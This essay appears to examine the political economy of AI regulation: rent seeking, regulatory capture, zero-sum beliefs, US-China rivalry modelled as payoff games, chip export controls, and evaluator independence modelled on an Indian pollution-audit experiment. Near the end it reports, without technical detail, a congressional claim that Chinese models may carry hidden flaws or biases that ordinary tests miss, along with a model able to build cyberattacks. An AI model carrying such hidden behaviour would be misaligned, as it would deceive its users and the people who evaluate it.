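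Free-riding is one reason groups may spend less on a political fight. Suppose 1,000 publishers would each gain $100,000 from a copyright rule, and 1,000 start-ups would each lose $100,000. If each side acted as a single group, the two sides would spend a total of $50 million. If every member decided alone how much to give, Hillman and Ursprung's formula gives a total of only $50,000, because each member counts only its own share of the benefit. Trade associations that collect dues would raise the total again.

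Tullock's other explanation was that politicians in democracies have to hide transfers from voters. A city that handed its bus drivers extra money for nothing would cause a scandal, so it might run nearly empty buses instead. The drivers gain less, which leaves less to fight over, but the city also pays for the wasted fuel. A rule that a licensed professional must sign off on an AI system's work could hide a transfer in the same way, by putting the professional's fee into the price. (It could also catch dangerous mistakes, which an empty bus can't.)

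Unequal stakes also reduce spending. Under the formula in *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017), a side that stands to gain $100 million and an opponent that stands to lose $10 million spend only about $9 million in total, and the first side wins 91% of the time. A political fight can therefore look quiet because one side has little hope of winning.

The model also treats all lobbying as waste, although some of it gives officials information they need. It assumes that the size of the prize is fixed in advance. That assumption suits an exclusive licence but not a safety rule, which might prevent a disaster and leave nearly everyone better off.

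### Seeing the world as zero-sum

People may believe a situation is zero-sum when it isn't. *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* (Davidai and Tepper, 2023) defines a zero-sum belief as the belief that one side's gains inevitably come at others' expense, regardless of how resources are actually distributed. A politician can win votes by appealing to such a belief even if it is false.

The largest American study is by Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, who surveyed about 20,400 people between October 2020 and July 2023. They asked how far people agreed with four statements:

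- If one ethnic group becomes richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, American citizens generally pay for it.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, other classes usually pay for it.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the researchers combined the answers into a single score. People with higher scores were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor and affirmative action, which the American left favours, but also stricter limits on immigration, which the right favours. Democrats scored somewhat higher on average, but the parties' scores overlapped heavily, and Republicans agreed more than Democrats with the statement about citizenship.

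Zero-sum thinking also varied with personal and family history. Scores were lower among immigrants and their descendants and among people whose families had moved up in income over the generations, and higher among people whose ancestors had been enslaved. Across 72 countries, people who had grown up during faster economic growth thought in less zero-sum terms. These are correlations, and a high score doesn't mean that someone is wrong. As Chinoy and colleagues note, slavery did enrich some people at the expense of others.

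Two research projects connect zero-sum beliefs to AI, though both deal with using the technology rather than regulating it. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) found in ten studies that people who saw humans and AI as competitors were more averse to AI, because they felt it threatened what makes humans special. *Zero-Sum Mindsets Explain Aversion to New Technology* (Nyilasy, Görgen and de Bellis) drew on surveys, experiments and a social media study with 39,004 participants in all. Most people thought that humans lose autonomy when a machine gains it, and this belief made them less willing to adopt the machine.

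The same beliefs probably affect how people vote on AI, but people can oppose AI without mistakenly believing it is zero-sum. A translator who expects to lose her job may agree that AI will make the country richer but expect to receive none of the money.

### Tabarrok's argument against AI regulation

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok used the politics of transfers to argue against regulation even for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that companies have poor incentives too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

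1. Governments consist of people pursuing their own interests, who don't reliably do what is best for society.
2. These people care little about harm that falls abroad or after the next election, and most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would do so.
3. They care a lot about small, well-organised groups, and about military competition with other countries.
4. So they will use new powers over AI to protect those groups and to build weapons.
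5. Safety campaigners can't prevent this, because even a very successful campaign gives governments powers that they will later redirect.

His evidence for the third step includes a 2023 Senate hearing with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about payments to local news organisations, and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 warning about humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman might have had "the effect on jobs" in mind.

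That exchange shows how easily a politician can hear a warning about extinction as one about employment. The second step is harder to accept as a general rule. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol even though most of the harm it prevented would have fallen abroad or decades later, which shows that short-sighted governments sometimes deal with long-term dangers. The treaty was relatively cheap and had DuPont's support, however, so it doesn't prove that they would accept something as expensive as slowing down AI.

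In the comments on the essay, one reader asked why anyone would instead trust companies, which care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that markets make owners think ahead. For example, a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. This is a good answer for harm to the owner's own property, but an AI company's share price may not reflect harm to strangers unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it.

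*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* tells a similar story in fictional form. An engineer worries that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager makes her work on a small fault in face recognition instead, because the safety agency won't approve the model until she fixes it. The law's supporters had wanted incompatible things, and the agency enforces whatever ended up in the law. The story illustrates the mechanism but isn't evidence of how often this would happen.

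### The National Environmental Policy Act

Tabarrok's main real-world example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970. It requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a mine on public land, before taking them. An agency can still approve a harmful project after studying the harm, but opponents can sue, arguing that the study missed something.

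Tabarrok argues that a law meant to protect the environment now hinders clean energy, with exemptions for oil and gas but none for wind and solar farms. The oil industry did get special treatment. In 2005 Congress created a shortcut for certain small oil and gas wells on public land, and federal auditors later found that the main land agency had used it for more than a quarter of the drilling permits it approved from 2006 to 2008. But he overstates the contrast. The Department of Energy already exempted small solar arrays on previously disturbed land, and it removed the size limit about a week after his essay appeared.

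The process is slow. A full impact statement took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House office that oversees them. In 2023 Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University examined large energy and transport projects that had needed one. Opponents had sued over almost two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and 38% of the wind projects. So the law did expose solar power to a higher rate of lawsuits than fossil fuel pipelines, at least among projects that needed a full statement. But most American wind and solar farms are on private land and often need no federal permit, in which case the act doesn't apply to them.

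A more recent case fits Tabarrok's theory better. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that would cut a full review to about 28 days for oil, gas, coal and several other kinds of energy, but not for wind or solar. Officials eased environmental review for the energy sources they preferred. However, an administration that disliked wind farms could also have refused them permits on public land without using this law.

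NEPA's benefits are hard to measure because they consist mostly of bad projects that agencies changed or dropped. James Watkins, the energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress "thank God for NEPA" because the review had kept his department from rushing into the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. Federal auditors reported in 2014 that agencies had little data on the law's costs or benefits.

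The environmental movement also won the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2011 that they would bring benefits of about $2 trillion in 2020, mainly by preventing early deaths, at a cost of about $65 billion. The agency may have overstated the benefits of its own programme, but even a tenth of them would be about three times the costs. Anyone predicting what a successful AI safety movement would achieve should consider this law as well as the one that delays solar farms.

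The environmental act is also an imperfect match for current AI laws. Opponents of a project use the act mainly by suing, and neighbours, rival businesses and campaign groups can all do so. Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the law's penalties, so a competitor can't use a gap in the paperwork to delay a model. An approval system that let outsiders challenge every decision in court would be much more vulnerable to such delays.

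### Whether "usually bad" means "don't try"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected that supporters of regulation already knew about capture. He said they argued that rules often go wrong but that a world without any would be in even more danger. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise, where the general risks of surgery don't settle whether this patient should have the operation.

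Other critics said evidence that governments regulate badly by default is a reason to distrust a call for "more regulation", but doesn't show that a particular rule will do harm. To show that, they argued, Tabarrok would have to explain why the rule resembles the environmental act more than it resembles the bans on leaded petrol or CFCs. He answered that campaigners don't control what happens after they succeed, and that by making people afraid of AI, they also build support for bad rules they never asked for.

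Kokotajlo agreed with part of this. He wouldn't campaign for regulation in general, and he had come to think that the most popular proposals, which combined testing models with reducing any risks found, could easily end up exempting the big companies. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits those systems are meant to have, and why anyone should believe they have them. Such a duty gives officials little to trade, because it doesn't let them decide who may sell what. He also thought a complete pause would be harder to corrupt than a complicated rule, though he didn't expect a pause.

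Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was less persuaded. He had seen little serious writing by safety campaigners on how capture might increase the danger, and he thought the strictest proposals could lead to totalitarian government or put AI in the hands of officials worse than companies at making it safe. He also thought people who believe disaster is nearly certain should be wary of drastic steps, because humanity's best hope is that they are wrong.

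The disagreement depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Matthew Barnett, another participant, noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would soon prevent most deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo thought that a one-year pause at the right moment would reduce the risk by more than 10 percentage points. Barnett put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, so he doubted that any single policy could reduce it by that much. A rule could lose most of its value to political bargaining and still be worth having if Kokotajlo is right, but if Barnett is right, even a modest loss might make it not worth having.

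So far, the American frontier AI laws haven't turned into the fight Tabarrok predicted. SB 53 doesn't cover copyright or lost jobs. The EU's AI Act fits his prediction better because it requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and summarize their training data, which rights holders had wanted. It may be too early to judge SB 53, though, since it has been in force for less than a year and the environmental act took decades to become what it is today.

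### Professions that AI threatens

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, described in more detail how a safety regulator might change. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written while California was debating SB 1047, he starts by assuming that AI will eventually threaten the income of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups can pressure regulators.

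He asks readers to imagine working at the new agency in the bill. The police and the FBI will take over if AI is causing disasters, and otherwise there is little to do except file paperwork from AI companies. Then parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools close, and the teachers' union wants something done. The agency has no power over education, but it regulates the models. Without anyone taking a bribe or even acting in bad faith, its staff could decide that a developer's safety documents aren't good enough after all, and legislators might reward them with a bigger budget.

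In a later paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) called a central regulator a legal "chokepoint" because every threatened profession could lobby the same office. He thought disputes between professions and consumers belong in legislatures, where voters can see them. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he predicted that economic protection would drive AI policy more than long-term risk.

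One of Ball's readers replied that refusing to create a small agency might lead to something worse, because legislators with no existing regulator to turn to could panic after a scandal and pass a broad new law. Both predictions are plausible, and they call for opposite policies. California eventually dropped the agency from SB 1047, so there is no evidence of whether it would have drifted. New York's new office for frontier developers will be a better test, because it can add to the reporting rules. It would need new powers from the legislature before it could do much for the teachers.

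The theory's greatest weakness is that professions don't need a regulator of AI models, because they already have licensing boards, friendly legislators and laws against unlicensed practice. Ball himself cites a Nevada bill that would require licensed humans to review AI's work. Most of the fights so far have taken place through these older channels.

### Medicine, law, driving and copyright

In 2024 California barred health insurers from letting AI alone decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary, so a doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision. The state's medical association sponsored the bill, which protects doctors' authority, but patients also have good reason to oppose denials made by software. In 2025 Illinois went further and banned AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000. The state's association of social workers supported the ban. The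 ban may save some people from dangerous advice, but it leaves those who can't afford a therapist with fewer choices. Whether such a law helps the public depends on how good the software is compared with the care people would otherwise get, if any.

Lawyers have resisted software since before modern AI. The North Carolina State Bar and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, disputed for years whether the company was practising law without a licence. Under a 2015 settlement, LegalZoom could keep selling if a licensed lawyer reviewed its blank forms. That seems reasonable, since one lawyer can check a form that thousands of customers will use. Requiring a lawyer to check every customer's document would have removed most of the savings.

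Truck drivers have had less success in California. The Teamsters union backed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck on public roads. The legislature passed both bills, but Governor Newsom vetoed them. An organised group with broad support in the legislature can therefore still lose, though the Teamsters may have lost to another organised group, the companies that build the trucks.

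The largest transfer has come from a lawsuit, which Anthropic settled in 2025 by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies wasn't. The payment is zero-sum, since the authors gain what the company loses. Future payments may not be, because they could encourage people to write books that would otherwise not exist. They could also create a barrier to entry, since the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic survived would have bankrupted almost any start-up.

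### Jobs and party politics

The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of American adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Fear of losing work may affect politics long before the work disappears. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports experiments in the United States and Britain in which people who had read that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions.

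Whether Americans will divide by party is less clear. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adults, about two in three said the government had done too little about AI, with almost no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans. On most other political issues, the partisan gap was at least 65 percentage points.

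Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports on a study in which researchers sorted about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada into four groups by what they thought AI would do to prices, products and jobs. Those who saw a threat wanted to prevent job losses, including by banning some systems, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These views lined up with existing party preferences.

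Both results can be true, because the surveys asked different things. People in both parties may agree that the government should act but disagree about whether to ban a system or retrain the workers it replaces. A politician who wants to use AI to divide voters would find that easier with jobs than with catastrophic risk, because very few people stand to gain from a disaster.

### Local votes on data centres

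Opponents of data centres have already won local votes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area and 21% supported one. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

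Neighbours of a proposed data centre are few enough to organise, and each has a lot to lose, while the people who would benefit from cheaper AI live all over the world and can't vote in the town. This differs from Olson's pattern, in which a small industry defeats a large unorganised public. Voters also don't need mistaken zero-sum beliefs to vote no, because if their bills go up and the profits go elsewhere, the project is a loss for them.

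A flat ban on data centres may still leave both residents and owners worse off than a deal would. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $50 million a year and cost each of 10,000 nearby households $1,000 a year in higher bills, noise and pollution, or $10 million altogether. If the owner paid each household $2,000 a year, the households would come out $10 million ahead and the owner would keep $30 million. A ban would save the households $10 million but give up the $50 million. Such deals are difficult because residents have to trust the company to pay for decades, and because people disagree about how much money would make up for noise or a drained aquifer.

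Bans on new data centres could also help some of the companies they seem to hurt. When towns refuse new sites, existing data centres become more valuable, and large technology companies own many of them. There's no sign that voters or campaigners intended this, so it wouldn't count as capture.

### A bargain over sulphur

In 1990, after a decade of deadlock over acid rain, Congress found a way to compensate those who would lose from a rule. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants, many of them in the Midwest, was damaging lakes and forests in the Northeast. Midwestern politicians didn't want their voters to pay for cleaner air elsewhere.

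The new law capped the power industry's emissions at roughly half their 1980 level and divided the total into allowances, each permitting one ton. Plants got most of them free and could trade them. Suppose two plants each have to cut 10,000 tons, and a cut costs $150 a ton at the first and $600 at the second. Without trading, they spend $7.5 million in total. If they can trade, the first plant can cut all 20,000 tons for $3 million and sell its 10,000 spare allowances to the second for $350 each. The second plant then pays $3.5 million instead of $6 million, and the first makes $500,000 instead of spending $1.5 million. Together they save $4.5 million while cutting emissions by the same amount.

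Lobbying was still common, and some politicians won extra allowances for plants in their own states. But since the law fixed the total, an extra allowance for one plant mostly meant fewer for the others. The fight over shares was therefore close to zero-sum and did little damage to the environmental goal. If Congress had set a separate limit for each plant instead, every successful lobbying effort would have added to the pollution.

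Emissions from power plants fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while the amount of electricity from coal rose by about a quarter. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins reviewed the programme in 2013 and estimated that most of the benefit came from better human health, worth tens of billions of dollars a year, while costs were a few billion at most. The cost was low partly because of luck. Deregulation had made it cheaper for railways to carry low-sulphur coal from the West, so many plants switched to it instead of installing expensive equipment.

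Most sides gained, but miners of high-sulphur coal in the East lost out. The Senate rejected a generous plan to compensate them by a single vote, and Congress approved a smaller retraining programme. The miners, who got the least, were the group most like the workers who now fear AI.

Congress could make this trade because sulphur emissions can be measured in tons. The electricity and water that a data centre uses are about as easy to measure, so a state could cap them and let companies trade allowances. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon, so developers can't trade allowances for it.

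## Rivalry between countries as a reason for fewer rules

Opponents of AI rules often argue that domestic rules help rival countries. If American developers have to wait for approval and Chinese developers don't, China might take the lead, and America's caution would have protected nobody. This argument could still be right even though it suits companies that want fewer rules. Its strength depends mostly on how valuable a lead is and how much both countries would lose from an accident.

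### The same choice in two games

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or light rules for AI. If only one country chooses light rules, it gains 10 points of advantage and the other loses 10. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B has strict rules | B has light rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strict rules** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **A has light rules** | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |

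This contest is zero-sum, because the numbers in every cell add up to zero. Light rules are better for A whatever B does, since A gets 10 instead of 0 if B is strict, and 0 instead of −10 if B is light. The same is true for B. Both countries therefore choose light rules, and since neither is worse off than if both had been strict, neither would gain from a treaty requiring strict rules.

Now suppose each country would lose 100 points in an AI accident, such as the release of an engineered virus, wherever it started. Each country with light rules adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an accident, which reduces each country's points by 15 on average.

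| | B has strict rules | B has light rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strict rules** | 0, 0 | −25, −5 |
| **A has light rules** | −5, −25 | −30, −30 |

Strict rules are now better for A whatever B does. If B chooses light rules anyway, A ends up 20 points behind but would do worse by copying B.

In both games, switching to light rules changes a country's own result by

G − pL

where G is the competitive advantage, p is the added chance of an accident and L is the damage an accident does to that country. Here that is 10 − 15 = −5. If light rules added only 5 percentage points of risk, it would be 10 − 5 = 5, so both countries would choose light rules and end up with −10 each, when they could have had 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A country in that position has a reason not to regulate alone, but also a reason to seek an agreement that both sides can check.

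### Abiri's case against deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up oversight to win the AI race (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Abiri argues that this belief makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer despite the new dangers. In the formula, G is small if the lead is brief or the rule barely slows developers, and pL is large if the technology is dangerous.

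His best evidence is how quickly leads disappear. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity, and its companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China.

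He is less convincing on what rules cost. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but leaves out the role of subsidies and cheaper batteries. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, but this may not hold for AI, because models go out of date in months while factories last for decades.

A defender of the race could also use Abiri's evidence to argue the opposite, because a short lead is easy to lose. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that a new Chinese open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Software companies can fix many flaws in five months. If a rule had delayed American developers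 by six months, the Chinese model might have come first, and anyone could have downloaded it. The lead could also start to grow if AI systems take over more of the research, since the better system would then build the better successor. And a country's own rules don't prevent accidents that start elsewhere. In the second table, A loses an average of 15 points to such accidents when only B has light rules.

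Rivalry between countries is a strong argument against long delays but a weak one against most existing American rules. Even by the highest estimate, complying with New York's law would barely delay a company with thousands of employees. But a 90-day waiting period like the one Amodei proposed could use up more than half of a five-month lead. Anyone who opposes a rule because of competition with China should therefore be able to say how many days the rule would delay American companies.

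### How politicians and companies use the argument

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, saying its requirements threatened American technological leadership. He used the same reasoning on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details. He said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to deal with the risks. Winning could help if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, but only if they use their lead to be careful.

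A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, his warning means G is so large that no accident could outweigh it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

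Companies have also cited the rivalry to argue for fewer rules. When OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025, it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models and described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. The argument predates the current AI boom. Abiri notes that Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company can cite China against almost any rule it dislikes, so each use of the argument needs its own evidence.

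In Europe the worry is more about income than military power. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, told the European Commission in 2024 that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. He blamed burdensome rules, but also scarce investment, expensive energy and divided national markets. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and two months later the Commission proposed delaying them.

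The AI Act can't have caused most of Europe's lag, because its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when European developers were already far behind. But investors may have stayed away because they expected strict rules. The zero-sum table describes this debate poorly, since a European hospital can benefit from a model that an American company built.

### What China regulates

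China's developers caught up while following Chinese rules, which require a security assessment and filing before they launch most public chatbots. This counts against the claim that any rule makes a country lose the race. However, the Chinese rules mainly control content and don't slow down training. The government also loosened them before they took effect. Abiri reports that the final version dropped the draft's general licensing requirement and its unrealistic demand that everything a model produces be true.

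China also restricts some AI exports. In August 2020 it added technologies such as speech recognition and personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports, so companies need a licence to transfer them abroad. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

The export list shows that Beijing will let its own companies risk losing foreign business, but it doesn't show that China would accept a slowdown, because a government that sees AI as zero-sum would still want export controls. An export control holds back a rival, while a safety rule at home holds back the country that adopts it.

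### American limits on chip sales

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, citing the risk that China's armed forces will use them. American AI developers gain because their Chinese competitors have less computing power, and Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers who can no longer buy the best American chips. The main loser is Nvidia, which expected new limits in 2025 to reduce its sales by $8 billion in one quarter.

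Abiri doubts that US export controls on chips work, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on Nvidia's H800 chips for about $6 million. He accepts that the total development cost was probably much higher. The H800 is weak evidence against tight controls, because Nvidia designed it to fall just within the 2022 limits and the US government didn't ban it until a year later. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the chip bans, not money. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, though not by enough to give American companies a lasting lead.

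Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been on opposite sides over China and open models all year, and that each man's position suits his company. Their disagreement is useful to legislators, who hear from a rich company on each side. But the government has a financial interest too. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the revenue. The payment doesn't make the chip less useful to an army, but it turns part of a security rule into a way to share revenue from sales.

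### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

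The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The bar would do more about some of the risks they describe than about others:

| Claimed risk | Evidence the chairs offer | What the bar would change |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will use the models | An American developer's report on the model from the Chinese company Zhipu; a US standards agency's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet; attacks on South Korean banks | Very little, because attackers could still download the models |
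| Models may contain hidden flaws or biases | Their finding that ordinary tests may miss such differences | Contractors and sensitive infrastructure would avoid them |
| American companies will come to depend on China | New licence terms for some large users; reports that Beijing considered restricting access | Fewer companies would build on the models |
| Chinese developers copy American models | Federal findings that they used fake accounts to collect American models' answers | They would lose some American business |

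The South Korean case illustrates the mismatch. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, so the banks would have been no safer if they had refused to use Chinese models. Hidden flaws are a better reason for the ban, particularly in a power grid, where one company's bad choice could harm people who had no say in it. The report also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

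The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it on American computers even if the developer stops releasing new models. But the chairs are right that a model can be harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because other companies can modify it, rename it and build it into their products.

American developers would gain from the bar because federal contractors would have to buy from them or use their open models. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the inquiry examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. If Congress adopted the bar without supporting a cheap American alternative, contractors would pay the higher price and pass much of it on to taxpayers.

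The committees consulted frontier developers, but none of this shows that the companies wrote the recommendation. In 2025 a bipartisan House report had already raised the idea of keeping Chinese models out of federal purchasing, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. In July 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee had favoured "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications". A ban on using Chinese models for any federal contract work would go further by covering tasks such as sorting a contractor's routine email, where it would protect American sales more clearly than security.

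### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold regular talks on the risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), by November Bessent was speaking of shared risks and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release.

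Rivals can agree on a hotline fairly easily because it doesn't slow either of them down. A hotline could reduce the damage from an accident if one country warned the other in time. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. A country might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed what its best models could do.

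A hotline can't replace rules because it doesn't remove the reason to race. In theory, it could even weaken the case for rules. If it halved the damage in the second table, one country's light rules would do 7.5 points of damage to each country instead of 15, which is less than the 10 points of advantage. Both countries would then choose light rules and end up at −15 each, worse than the 0 they had with strict rules and no hotline. Governments probably don't calculate like this, and a hotline is still worth having.

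### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that covers the models themselves. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
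- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Almost any government could sign these because they contain no thresholds, tests or penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion, and countries will then start to see who gains from them. A limit on training computation would hurt the United States most, for example, while a test that open-weight models struggle to pass would hurt China. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a report by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

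Earlier declarations avoided these fights because they required very little. Abiri observes that the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety, bound its signatories only to meet again. The Montreal Protocol went further and penalized countries that refused to join by restricting trade in CFCs with them. Governments could try something similar with advanced chips, but they would need a way to check what a foreign developer was training, and the United States would have to offer China chips that it now withholds.

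Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), even though members of parliament want stronger oversight at home. In the prisoner's dilemma, waiting makes sense for a rule that would make a country lose its lead, but less sense for incident reporting, which California already requires and which costs little. AI companies will avoid a British law for as long as the G20 talks last, without having to lobby against one.

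## Ways to make rules harder to capture

Legislators have several ways to make AI rules harder for companies to capture. Researchers have tested one, independent auditing, in a large experiment, but there is less evidence for the others.

### Auditors whom the company doesn't choose

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to write a report the client will like. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a way to remove that reason in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting factories there to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could audit the same factory for only three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But factories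 paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, usually less than a proper one cost, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the state's two largest cities. For a random half of them, the researchers changed four things:

- They picked the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
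- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it, where officials were less likely to scrutinize it. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

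The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the measurements. Suppose an auditor would earn $500,000 from a lenient report and its licence is worth $4 million to it. A 20% chance of losing the licence because of a repeat test means an average loss of $800,000, which is more than the auditor would gain from leniency. At a 10% chance, the average loss falls to $400,000, so leniency is still profitable.

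### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

AI developers still do most of the testing of their own models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and found that developers had carried out 68% of them. There were few outside evaluators, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Most outsiders haven't had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

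Recent laws mostly let developers choose their evaluators. Illinois requires an annual audit, but the developer hires the auditor. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations". The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets such an organisation accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This safeguard is limited because the company can still consider the result when deciding whether to hire the organisation again. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office notes that the scheme is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can skip the assessment.

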